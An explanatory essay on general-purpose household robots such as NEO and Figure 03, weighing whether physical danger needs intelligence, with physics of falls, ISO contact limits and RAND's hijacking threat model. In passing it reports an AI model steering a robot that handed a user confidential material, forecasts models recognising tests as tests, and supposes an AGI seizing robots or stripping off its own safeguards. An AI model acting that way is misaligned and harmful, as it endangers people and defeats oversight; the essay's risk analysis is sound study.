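# Does a household robot need to be intelligent to be dangerous? Onboard computing and physical risk

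## What a household robot is, and what danger and intelligence mean here

A general-purpose household robot is a mobile robot with one or more arms, sold to do many different chores, such as fetching, tidying, folding laundry and loading a dishwasher. The best-known kind is the humanoid, which has a head, two arms and usually two legs. Unlike the robot vacuums and mowers that many households already own, which each do one job set by the maker, a general-purpose robot has no fixed job, and its arms can carry a pan of boiling water as well as towels.

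A household robot could hurt someone by toppling onto them, by putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove because its software misinterpreted what was in the kitchen, or by carrying out a plan to hurt them. People would call the robot dangerous in all three cases, but only the last requires much intelligence. Whether a household robot needs to be intelligent to be dangerous therefore depends on what "intelligent" and "dangerous" mean, and on what the robot consists of.

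The range runs from a robot vacuum to a humanoid. The vacuum is an armless disc of about 4 kg that rolls across the floor. The humanoid weighs 80 kg, about as much as a grown man and rather more than the home models that makers now advertise.

### What is on sale and what is only planned

NEO, from the Californian company 1X, stands 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists a four-hour battery, a soft polymer covering, and the strength to lift 70 kg and carry 25 kg. It also lists a head injury criterion below 250. Engineers calculate this crash-test score from how hard a blow accelerates the head. 1X gives no test conditions with the number.

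NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that it would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from its first day. They also advertised laundry and tidying, but for any chore NEO cannot yet do, the owner books a 1X employee to guide it remotely. NEO will not cook at first, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a report on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

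Orders for NEO run well ahead of deliveries. 1X (2026) announced in April that full-scale production had begun and that customers had reserved the first year's output of more than 10,000 robots within five days. At that point, the robots being produced were going to the company's own laboratory and to internal home testing. In the autumn, Market Business News reported that 1X was still taking pre-orders and described the company's dates as "company plans, rather than evidence of widespread household deployment". A product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq instead describes NEO as already on sale and working at "roughly 60-70% autonomy". That figure deserves little weight, because it does not appear on 1X's product page and the lawyer does not explain what it measures.

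Figure, another Californian company, is further from selling to households. It lists its Figure 03 at 61 kg and 173 cm, with a 20 kg payload and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, but gives no price. Wallstreetcn's *Figure CEO* (2026) reported in May that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, plans to lease the robot to households for about $600 a month. Figure began early tests in homes in late 2025, according to Mondaq. In the company's own later trials in unfamiliar homes, the robots completed whole chores in 56% of their attempts.

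Cheaper humanoids have reached buyers sooner. Mondaq reports that the Chinese maker Unitree has started shipping its R1 at $4,900. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that PrimeBOT, also Chinese, began delivering its Q1 and T1 on October 1, 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and had built 10,000 robots by early November. The newspaper describes this market as one for companions, assistants and service platforms, roles quite different from household chores such as loading a dishwasher. Tesla is targeting the end of 2027 for its first deliveries of Optimus to outside customers, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*.

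Shipment totals are a poor guide to how many of these machines do housework. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Market researchers cited by Global Times credit the largest supplier, AgiBot, with 8,400 units and 44% of the market, apparently for the first half of 2026. That implies about 19,000 units worldwide in six months, well below the pace needed to meet the projection. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics firm LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids last year, but only the low thousands were doing work and most of the rest were used for entertainment. This is one founder's guess, but it is consistent with the product pages.

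### From the motors up

A robot's control system consists of layers, and the layers nearest the motors run fastest. The joint controllers form the lowest layer. Each is a small circuit that measures a motor's current and the joint's angle, compares them with the targets set by the layer above, and corrects the difference. O'Sullivan, Johnson and Naughton, in *Inside the Distributed Brain*, a blog article for the chip maker Analog Devices, say these loops take under five milliseconds and run in the joint or hand itself. When a glass starts to slip, the fingers have to tighten before a signal could travel to the main computer and back.

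The next layer is the balance controller, which keeps shifting a two-legged humanoid's weight so that it doesn't fall over. Lifting a pot immediately changes the robot's balance. Engineers used to write this layer by hand. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes replacing 109,504 lines of code with a neural network of 10 million parameters (numbers set during training). Figure trained the network in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. The network takes in the state of every joint and the motion of the body, and sends commands to the motors a thousand times a second. Engineers can inspect code line by line, but they can hardly do the same with 10 million parameters.

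Above balance sits the learned movement policy, which in the newest robots is a vision-language-action model (VLA): a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Figure's *Helix*, which introduced an earlier version that moved only the upper body, shows how one works. The model has two parts:

- A large network of 7 billion parameters receives the camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and an instruction in words. It condenses them into a list of numbers that stands for what the robot should be doing, and refreshes the list seven to nine times a second.
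- A small network of 80 million parameters takes the latest list together with fresh images, and issues targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

The robot therefore sends about 25 movement commands for every update of its picture of the scene. If someone bumps its arm, the small network can respond within a few milliseconds, but the robot can't recognise that the person is a toddler reaching for the pan until the large network has processed the scene. Figure trained both networks together on about 500 hours of movement from robots that people steered remotely, and used another AI model to write the instruction that would have led to the movement in each clip.

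The task planner turns a chore into an ordered list of steps. In Helix 02, the large, slow network also does this, producing goals such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it" and then "Carry the bowls to the counter". Figure's demonstration included 61 actions in four minutes, or about one every four seconds.

All these layers can run on board, and in the newest home robots they normally do. Figure ran all of the first Helix on two low-power graphics processors inside the robot. 1X builds NEO around an NVIDIA computer, the Jetson Thor, so that perception, reasoning and decisions can run without heavy use of remote servers. The boundaries between layers vary by maker. O'Sullivan and colleagues allow 5 to 20 milliseconds for whole-body control and 50 or more for a learned policy, while Figure allows 1 and 5 milliseconds.

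The network link connects the robot to everything outside the home. NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. The link's timing is described by a delay, rather than by a rate as in the other layers. This delay varies from moment to moment, and O'Sullivan and colleagues warn that the variation can disrupt a moving robot more than a constant delay would. Makers therefore keep balance and reflexes off the network. Chore lists, new software and instructions from a person elsewhere can go over it because they still work when delayed.

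The last layer is a person who controls the robot remotely. When a NEO owner books help, a 1X employee puts on a virtual-reality headset, looks through the cameras in the robot's head and steers its movements. 1X also lets owners do this from their own headsets. Engineers call this teleoperation, and it is one way for an outside intelligence to control a robot that has little intelligence of its own.

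| Layer | Typical rate | Where it runs | Counterpart in a robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint controllers | More than 200 corrections a second | In the joint or hand | Controllers for wheels and brushes |
| Balance controller | 50 to 1,000 a second | On board | None, since it cannot fall over on a flat floor |
| Movement policy (VLA) | About 200 a second for movement, 7 to 9 for understanding the scene | On board | Steering rules for walls and furniture |
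| Task planner | A new step every few seconds | Usually on board, sometimes remote | A map and a cleaning schedule |
| Network link | No fixed rate; the delay varies | Between the home and outside | Phone app and software updates |
| Remote operator | A few corrections a second, at human reaction speed | Outside the home | Normally none |

### Hazard, severity and risk

Safety engineers divide the everyday idea of "danger" into hazard, severity and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm. The vacuum is a hazard when it stops in a dark hallway where somebody may trip on it, and the humanoid is a hazard whenever it stands, because its 80 kg body stays upright only while the balance controller works. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with probability, so a hazard that could cause grave harm may carry less risk than one that often causes minor harm. Suppose a vacuum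 trips somebody once in five years and leaves a bruise, while a humanoid falls on somebody once in a century and breaks a hip. Which machine carries the greater risk depends on how many bruises we treat as equal to one broken hip, and readers could not see that judgement in a single combined number.

The probability of harm also depends on how much the robot does. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it still makes 100 mistakes. Most will be harmless, such as dropping a sock. The risk comes from the few that happen while the robot is holding a kettle or standing over a child, and the 99% figure does not measure how often those occur.

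The physical envelope is the greatest mass, speed, force and reach a robot's body is capable of, whatever software controls it. A robot's ordinary behaviour can be a misleading guide to its envelope. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) presented NEO as slow-moving. 1X lists a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, but a top running speed of 6.2 and a hand speed of 8.0. Since the energy of a moving body grows with the square of its speed, NEO has about twenty times as much energy running as walking. Its envelope includes running, even though an owner may never see it run. A speed limit that exists only in software lowers the risk while it holds, but does not shrink the envelope, because other software could remove it. A weaker motor would shrink the envelope. The vacuum's envelope is tiny on every count, since it weighs 4 kg, moves slower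 than a walk and cannot reach above the ankle.

### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to understand a situation, plan several steps and adapt when something gets in the way. It does not imply consciousness or malice. Current home robots show some of each ability, mostly in videos their makers chose to release. In an example of understanding, Figure reports that a robot told to pick up "the desert item" chose a toy cactus. The dishwasher video shows several dozen steps in a workable order, although The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes were plastic and that Figure published neither error rates nor the number of attempts. In November 2026 Adcock posted a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 picks up an apple, a man moves the table, and the robot finds the apple again. Elon Musk had named this as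 a test that such robots fail. Dir.bg accepts the clip as an answer to him, but not as proof that the robot can handle any unfamiliar task.

The vacuum has the same abilities to a small degree. It plans a route and steers around a chair that was not there yesterday, though it understands almost nothing about what a chair is for.

Intelligence in this sense belongs to whatever is controlling the robot, so it can change while the body stays the same. When a 1X employee controls NEO, it has a person's understanding of the kitchen but is still limited by its own body. SMARTmania describes an early press test in which a person steered every movement. NEO still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

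### Able to injure, likely to injure, able to pursue harm

A robot is able to injure if its physical envelope is large enough to hurt a person, whatever software it runs. The vacuum barely qualifies, but the 80 kg humanoid qualifies even with the simplest program or one that has failed, because a fault in mid-step can make it fall on someone beside it.

Risk here means how likely a robot is to injure someone, and intelligence can raise or lower it. A robot that understands that a pan is hot will have fewer accidents with pans, but its owner will also trust it with more work, in more rooms, with people nearby, which gives it more chances to injure someone. An 80 kg humanoid that spends the year in its charger may well injure fewer people than a vacuum that crosses the hallway every evening.

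A robot can pursue harm only if its control system can keep a harmful aim, choose steps towards it and try something else when a step fails. This ability is separate from any wish to hurt, because the aim could come from a person's instruction as easily as from a software fault. With the best planner in the world, the vacuum might work out where to stop on the landing so that somebody trips, but it would still weigh 4 kg and have no hands to open a door. Without a planner, the 80 kg humanoid can break someone's bone by accident but cannot follow the injured person into the next room to do it again. If it had a network link to a capable planner, it might be able to do so with no change to its motors or weight.

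## The argument that modest intelligence keeps the risk bounded

If a robot without a planner can break a bone but cannot pursue anyone, a strong body with a modest computer may look safe enough for a home. Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The robot's physical envelope caps the harm it can do by contact.
2. Worse harm needs planning, which a robot of modest intelligence cannot do.
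3. The computer the robot carries caps how well it can plan.
4. That cap does not rise quickly or unnoticed.

The argument's conclusion is that the worst harm the robot can do is limited and someone can test for it before the robot enters a home.

This argument is reconstructed from partial statements by several authors. Some state a premise only to answer it, and none seems to defend all four premises together. Few sources discuss the subject, and the essay *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* finds almost nobody asking what progress in robotics means for catastrophic risk. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) come closest to the whole argument in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, but they offer it as advice on how to build robots, not as a description of the robots now on sale.

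A bounded risk can still be large. If the limit allows a broken hip or a death, a family might reasonably refuse the risk.

### What each premise contributes

The envelope is the most solid part of the argument because an engineer can measure it on a test bench, and the result holds whether the cause of harm is a programming error, a hack or a malicious plan. According to the survey *From bits to atoms* (2026), limits on force and pressure were among the core safety methods for collaborative robots, which work close to people, before AI-driven robots shifted attention to behaviour. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) still calls for limits on force, torque, speed and proximity that a humanoid will not exceed "even if commanded". But it discusses these limits as part of a model's training, and trained limits do not shrink the envelope.

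The other premises concern only intelligence, so without the envelope no one can calculate a worst case, even for a robot that cannot plan at all. With it, the limit may still be uncomfortably high. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that engineers still have problems to solve before people can safely stand near a walking two-legged humanoid, and how bad a fall can be depends on the physics of impact. The limit also covers only the harm the robot's body does by touching someone. If the robot spills a pan of hot oil, the heat comes from the stove, so measuring the robot's motors won't show how badly the oil can burn a child.

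The premise about planning is meant to cover what the envelope leaves out. It is appealing because hurting someone who resists is complicated. The attacker has to find the victim, get through a door and respond when the victim runs. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the founding paper of the non-profit Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), attributes to a sceptical reader the view that robots are "only as dangerous as the intelligence that directs them". PAISI replies that safety work on chatbots does not carry over to robots, but this does not rebut the sceptic's view. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory to probe robots for dangerous behaviour, likewise say that the risk largely depends on how sophisticated the AI is, how freely the body can move and how far the system can act on its own.

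But severe harm doesn't always require planning. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025) separate purposeful harm from accidents and list a lack of understanding among the causes of accidents. Their example is a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Alt and colleagues give a more serious example, a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. In both cases a more intelligent robot would have been safer. If enough of the serious harm in a home is of this kind, modest intelligence limits only the risk of deliberate harm, such as a robot hunting someone through the house, and the robot may still cause a serious accident, such as a house fire.

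The premise about the computer is appealing because a data sheet lists processing speed and memory, so an inspector could limit a robot's planning without understanding the billions of parameters in its software. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed a general version of this, in which human-level AI would be made safer by restricting its processing, memory and storage. They would give it less storage than the compressed text of the English Wikipedia, then about 12 gigabytes, so that it could not carry all human knowledge. That limit looks very low now, since the larger network in Figure's first Helix, which Figure uses to handle household objects, takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

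Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that hardware limits are not enough on their own. A count of operations per second is a poor guide if the program is more efficient than a brain, and an AI that can buy computing power online is no longer limited by the machine it started on. A household robot would not need to buy any, because a planner elsewhere could send it instructions over Wi-Fi. If the premise fails in this way, the envelope still holds, but the robot now plans as well as the best planner that can reach it, which is not listed on any data sheet.

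Keeping the intelligence on board also has a drawback. PAISI points out that companies protect their strongest chatbots partly by keeping them on their own servers, where users can only send requests. Whoever has the robot also has the model inside it, and may be able to retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful instructions. A modest planner that users can alter is not obviously safer than a better one kept on a company's servers.

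The argument also assumes that a robot's capability stays fixed over time. Its processors do not change after sale, so a robot that cannot plan an attack in the laboratory should be just as incapable in a kitchen five years later. The papers that touch on this assumption mostly give reasons to doubt it. Perlo and colleagues think VLAs could bring robotics a "ChatGPT moment" with "sharp jumps in capability". Liu and colleagues describe ways of compressing a large model to run on a robot's limited computer, so the same processors may later support better planning. If capability can jump, perhaps through a software update, a laboratory result holds only for the software tested.

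The remaining claim is that testing can establish the limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls a claim of this form "capability-limited" and distinguishes two kinds. A control-based claim rests on a design choice, such as giving a system no internet connection. An intrinsic claim rests on something the AI is assumed to be unable to do or is trained to refuse. The bounded-risk argument needs both. An inspector can check that a robot has a small motor or no antenna, but can only infer that it plans badly from watching it fail. The robot may have failed only because the testers did not find the right instruction.

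Critics object most strongly on this point. PAISI expects that robots that visibly fail will not sell. It is more concerned about robots that do well in every evaluation and then cause harm in a situation nobody evaluated. It cites an experiment in which the AI model Claude, steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to the user, although the same model refuses to give away a user's secrets in text. Alt and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance all the safe ways for a robot to move around a kitchen with a child in it. They also expect advanced models to recognise simulated tests as tests, so good behaviour in simulation would be weak evidence of good behaviour in a home. This forecast about advanced models applies least to the modest planner that the argument assumes.

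### One body, four controllers

In a hypothetical case, a 60 kg humanoid robot in a family's kitchen is run by four controllers in turn. Its motors, weight and onboard computer stay the same.

The first example is a robot arm controlled by a timer, which plays back one recorded wiping movement at six every evening. The arm hits anyone standing in its way. It may also sweep a pan off the stove, but only if somebody has left the pan in its path.

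A robot controlled by a VLA can pick things up, so it can also misuse them. Asked to give a child something to play with, it might choose a knife. It can also hit a particular person if someone else picks the target. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could write an instruction, or arrange a scene in front of the cameras, that a VLA would turn into a dangerous movement. However, if the victim leaves and shuts the door, a simple VLA has no plan for getting through it.

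A remote operator with a headset can choose the victim herself. If she sees a parent reaching for the off switch, she can back the robot away, or she can wait until the parent has gone to bed. She is limited mainly by the robot's body. In the early press test of NEO, a remote operator took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water, so a parent who moves quickly would probably reach the switch first. An operator can also steer only one robot properly at a time, so attacking a hundred homes at once would take about a hundred willing operators.

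The last controller is a frontier AI agent, one of the strongest general models, which runs in a data centre and pursues a goal over many steps. If it can drive the body as well as the person did, copies of it could drive a hundred robots together and share what every camera sees, without recruiting anyone. Alt and colleagues also raise the possibility that a capable robot could use its hands to remove its own physical safeguards. A robot that took off its padding would hit harder with the same motors, so at this level even the envelope depends a little on intelligence.

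| Controller | A blow | A misused object | A chosen victim | Evading someone who tries to stop it | Coordination across many robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Yes | Only by chance | No | No | Only the same movement at the same moment |
| VLA | Yes | Yes | If somebody else picks the target | Hardly | Only if somebody else directs them |
| Remote human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly | About one operator per robot |
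| Frontier AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The risk of misused objects does not rise steadily down the table. The remote human would rarely give a child a knife by mistake, so she is safer than the VLA in this respect unless she means harm.

The timer's entry for coordination is a problem for the bounded-risk argument. PAISI notes that one compromised update channel affects many robots at once. An attacker could send the same violent movement to every robot of one model, set for six o'clock. The robots would need no intelligence, because the attacker would have done the planning himself beforehand. Many of them would hit nothing, but across 10,000 homes some would hit people.

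How much the frontier agent adds depends on what holds today's humanoids back. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate on when AI systems could sustain themselves without people. Cotra leans towards blaming "bad brains". Lee also blames the body, because the hands have too little touch and precision and the machines need too much repair. If Cotra is right, a better controller could make robots that people already own considerably more dangerous. On Lee's view, even a brilliant controller would struggle with the door handle, and the body would limit deliberate harm more tightly than its mass and speed suggest.

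### RAND's case for leaving capability out

Vermeer and colleagues write about national security, and their robots include driverless cars and drones. They fear that someone will use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, to take over robots in large numbers. They also consider an AGI that does so on its own account. They compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, since like a disloyal employee it is already in the building. Their threat table sorts the possible effects by attacker and by scale:

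| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalks or threatens leaders, staff and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency by humans, AI and robots | General warfare by humans, AI and robots |
| Organised group | Stalks or threatens opposing groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign by humans, AI and robots | Several mass-casualty events |
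| Individual | Stalks people and their families, extorts money | Lone or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

A household robot fits most naturally on the left of the table, and RAND's own example is a home robot ordered to intimidate or assault a particular person. The paper's most damaging scenarios involve fleets and explosives. In the most detailed one, robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, an area where about a million people live or work, while other vehicles block the highways. A household humanoid would add little to such an attack. The table lists what an attacker might attempt, but it leaves out accidents, and the paper doesn't estimate the probability of any entry.

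RAND's main design principle is "least functionality," a computer security term for leaving out any feature the job does not require. A robot would get only the sensors, speed, torque, joints and processing power its tasks require, and no arms if it never has to handle anything. Anyone who wanted to add a capability would have to justify it. RAND notes that a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

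Vermeer and colleagues come closest to the premise that the onboard computer limits a robot's planning when they discuss hijacking. They write that a robot without the hardware to run a large AGI model is "likely less useful to an AGI-enabled adversary". This cautious claim doesn't cover accidents, and a less useful robot could still be of some use to a hijacker. The paper reports no test of the claim, which is also much weaker if the adversary runs the model elsewhere and controls the robot by radio.

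The paper's list of possible policies would partly close that gap. One policy would ban wireless reception except from authorised sources, and another would allow software updates only at rest, over a wire, at an authorised charging station. Another option would keep AGI out of the systems that control mobile robots and use narrow AI built for navigation and the task at hand. But the list would also require an encrypted wireless channel for human control and receivers for keep-away and shutdown signals, so the robot would still have a radio, and the limit on its planning would depend on that radio's security.

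Least functionality is also hard to apply to a robot sold on its ability to do any chore. A vacuum needs no hands, but a robot meant to cook, carry laundry and answer the door needs nearly every capability. RAND recognises this problem, says that general-purpose robots carry greater risk than specialised ones, and would encourage designers to specialise. A smaller onboard computer would not necessarily mean less intelligence in the home either, because NEO would probably rely more on remote servers if its computer were weaker than the one 1X chose.

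RAND worries most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing for an AGI model. The paper suggests that governments might ban such robots in some sensitive settings or regulate them carefully. It calls for a ban in every civilian setting only on generally capable, AGI-enabled robots that carry weapons. For other robots, the limits depend on the setting. A robot vacuum, for example, is usually fine in a house but should stay out of the Oval Office. One option for housekeeping robots is to limit their speed so that collisions with people are less dangerous.

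Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans would be desirable or feasible. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and people would first have to agree that a ban was worth its economic cost. Enforcement would also be hard because malicious builders would ignore the rules, law-abiding companies could satisfy the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots. The researchers find few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of capabilities without a real economic sacrifice.

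The paper is no more confident that a robot will stay only as capable as it was when sold. It warns that robots with this combination might be "one software update or hack away" from taking part in an insurgency. The warning applies to robots whose computers can already run the stronger model. Leaving out such a computer is supposed to keep a robot out of this group, but this works only as long as the models an attacker would want remain too large for home robots' computers.

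## Harm that needs no intelligence: weight, speed, force and falls

The first premise of the bounded-risk argument is that a robot's body limits the harm it can do by contact. For a two-legged robot, that limit is at least the harm it can do by falling over, which can happen without a target, a plan or working software.

### The energy of a fall

A standing robot stores energy because its weight is off the ground. The amount is its mass times the acceleration of gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) times the height of its centre of mass, the point at which it would balance. With the centre of mass at 0.9 m, a 30 kg robot and an 80 kg robot store:

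- 30 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 265 joules
- 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 joules

These figures are slightly too high, because a robot lying on the floor still has some thickness.

Since 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration has let operators fly some drones over people if a crash would cause no worse injury than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules). With extra restrictions on where the drone flies, the limit rises to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules). The lighter robot's fall carries about eight times the higher limit, and the heavier robot's about twenty-one times. In *The use of quantitative computed tomography to estimate risk of fracture of the hip from falls*, Lotz and Hayes (1990) broke donated thigh bones in a simulated sideways fall and found that the bones absorbed only about 5 to 50 joules before they fractured.

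A person under a falling robot would absorb only part of its energy, because some goes into the floor and some into bending the robot's own parts. A broad, soft surface also does less damage than a narrow, hard one. The energy depends on how far the robot has fallen when it hits. A stiff robot that pivots about its feet has released only 29% of its energy when it is leaning at 45 degrees, which is 78 joules for the lighter robot and 207 for the heavier. It would hit an adult standing next to it at around that point or earlier, a toddler later, and a baby on a play mat after nearly the full fall. The same fall is therefore worse for a smaller person, who is also easier to injure. Either robot could plausibly break a bone, and the 80 kg one could plausibly kill a small child.

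The energy of a robot's fall grows quickly with its size. Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its volume, and therefore its mass, by eight. It also doubles the height of the centre of mass, so the robot falls with sixteen times the energy. A robot only 50% bigger in every direction falls with about five times the energy.

### Brooks's three metres

Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking humanoid, partly because of its weight and partly because of how it balances. Human legs are springy, with tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next, but most humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors instead. When the robot starts to tip, the motors put a large amount of energy into the legs. If it recovers, the legs release that energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. If it doesn't, the legs have nothing to push against,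 so they swing fast and can hit anyone in the way. The 706 joules above don't include this energy because they are based only on the robot's weight.

Brooks warns the many people who have felt safe next to a half-size humanoid not to assume that a full-size one is only a little more dangerous. He says that a robot twice the size needs eight times as much energy, assuming that it grows by the same proportion in every direction and accelerates just as fast. The real figure may be higher, he adds, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, so a bigger robot may need disproportionately thick legs. Strictly, eight is the ratio of the masses, and so of the forces needed for the same acceleration. Sixteen is the better figure for the energy of a fall, because the bigger robot also falls twice as far.

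However, the home robots now on offer do not follow this law. Figure 03 is 3% taller than NEO, so uniform scaling would make it about 9% heavier, but it has twice the mass (61 kg against 30). With the same centre of mass, its fall would carry about 540 joules. The designer's choice of components matters much more here than the robot's height.

Brooks gives no injury statistics to support his 3-metre distance, but he had one bad experience when Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, fell while he was much too close to it. He also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids, and this may bias him. But he points out that the makers' own videos rarely show anyone close to a walking humanoid without a big table in between, and that observation is harder to attribute to rivalry.

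### How hard a robot may touch someone

Engineers have a more exact method for ordinary bumps. It appears in ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robot arms that work next to people without a fence. In 2025 ISO moved this material into its revised standard for industrial robot systems, ISO 10218-2. The method models a bump as two masses colliding with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh and bone of the body part the robot hits.

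The calculation needs four numbers:

- **Permitted force (F).** For a hand, this is 140 newtons if the robot presses or traps it. It is twice as much, 280 newtons, for a short blow after which the hand can move away.
- **Tissue stiffness (k).** A hand resists with 75 newtons for each millimetre of squeeze, or 75,000 newtons per metre.
- **The person's effective mass.** This is the part of the body that takes part in the blow. For a hand it is 0.6 kg, because the hand can move without the rest of the person.
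- **The robot's effective mass.** The specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the robot is carrying.

The two masses combine into one, μ, by multiplying them and dividing by their sum. At the deepest point of the squeeze, all the energy of the relative movement is in the spring, so ½μv² = F²/2k. Solving for the speed gives the limit:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

Suppose a robot arm with 6 kg of moving parts is carrying a 1 kg saucepan and hits somebody's hand in mid-air. The robot's effective mass is 4 kg, μ is 0.52 kg, and the highest permitted speed is 280 ÷ √(0.52 × 75,000), or about 1.4 metres per second, which is a fairly relaxed arm movement. A blow at that speed carries about half a joule, roughly 1/500 of the energy the 30 kg robot releases in a fall. NEO's top hand speed of 8.0 metres per second is almost six times this limit, although its arm may weigh less than the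 one assumed here.

A hand flat on a kitchen counter cannot move away, so the full 4 kg counts in the calculation. To stay within the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand, the robot could move at no more than about 0.26 metres per second. This is a rough estimate, because the formula is meant for blows to a hand that is free to move, but it shows why a robot that is safe to bump into in the middle of a room may not be safe to work beside at a counter.

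### What the contact limits leave out

ISO's pressure limits mark where pain begins, well below where injury begins. ISO based them on a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person felt pain. A robot that somewhat exceeds a limit will therefore cause pain before it causes injury. This margin is sensible for a factory, where everyone near the robot is a working adult.

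Many homes have children, but the specification has no values for a child's hand or chest. A designer cannot get them by scaling down the adult values, because a child's bones and tissues differ in stiffness as well as in size. The specification also has no values for a frail person of 85. A push that would not injure a healthy adult could make such a person fall and break a hip, and the model does not account for the fall.

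The specification has an even bigger gap for blows to the head, because it permits none to the skull, forehead or face and so gives no safe speed for them. A factory can comply by keeping the arm below head height. This is hardly possible at home, where an average two-year-old is about 85 cm tall. The hand of a robot as tall as NEO hangs about 75 cm above the floor, so the robot can hit a child that size in the face without raising its arm.

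1X says its NEO robot has a head injury criterion of less than 250. The score is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, raised to the power of 2.5 and multiplied by the duration in seconds, measured over the part of the impact that gives the highest result. An average of about 49 times gravity for 0.015 seconds gives 250. American car crash rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old, so 250 would be a good result. But without the test conditions, nobody outside the company can tell whether the figure is for a slow arm, a fast arm or the whole robot landing on a head.

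The specification also sets separate limits for force and pressure, because the same push does more harm through a narrow edge than through a palm. With a household robot, the edge may be on an object it is holding, and if that object is a kitchen knife, any force limit offers almost no protection.

### Why switching the robot off can make it fall

For almost any fault in a fixed factory arm, someone can hit the emergency stop, which cuts the power and makes brakes lock the joints, so the arm stays where it is. A robot on two legs needs power to stay upright. If its joints lock in the middle of a step, it topples stiffly, and if they go limp, its knees buckle. "If you do that with a humanoid, it can fall over and crush you," Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, said in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. A rigid body 1.8 m tall that starts five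 degrees off vertical hits the floor in about 1.3 seconds, which leaves a parent little time to pull a child away.

Factories can also keep people and robots apart. Friedrich (2026) points out in *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware* that a home robot cannot depend on this separation, so it has to detect its own faults and move quickly to a safe state. Friedrich works for a company that sells chips for robot joints, but the point does not depend on those chips. For a humanoid, the safe state is sitting, kneeling or lying down. To get there, the robot needs power, working joints and a working balance controller for a second or more, and any of these may have just failed.

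Engineers usually trust the emergency stop more than any other part of a machine because it works whatever the software is doing. A humanoid, however, needs some of its walking software to stop safely. In the newest robots, this includes the neural network that keeps them balanced.

### Limits in the body and limits in software

Low mass is the most dependable remedy because it reduces the energy of every fall and collision, and no software fault can add weight. The owner can still add weight by giving the robot something to carry. A NEO that falls while holding its full 25 kg load at the height of its centre of mass releases about 486 joules, compared with 265 when it carries nothing.

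Tendon drives lighten a robot's moving parts by placing the motors further up the arm or in the body, where they pull on cords, much as the muscles in a forearm move the fingers. High gearing makes a blow from an arm feel heavier than the arm looks, because a motor geared down 100 to 1 resists a sudden push as though its spinning part had 10,000 times its real inertia. Cords with little gearing avoid much of this. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's hands have tendon drives, touch sensing and force control. A software update cannot remove the cords, but force control is only as good as the sensors and the program that uses them.

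Padding lowers the peak force of a blow by making it last longer. If a cover is as soft as the tissue behind it, the combined spring is half as stiff, and the formula above allows a speed about 40% higher. This helps with bumps, but padding does very little about falls. To stop the 30 kg robot with an average force of 280 newtons, the limit for a short blow to the chest, the padding would have to compress by 95 cm, and for the 80 kg robot by 2.5 m. With 5 cm of foam under the lighter robot, the average force would still be about 5,300 newtons if a person took the whole fall.

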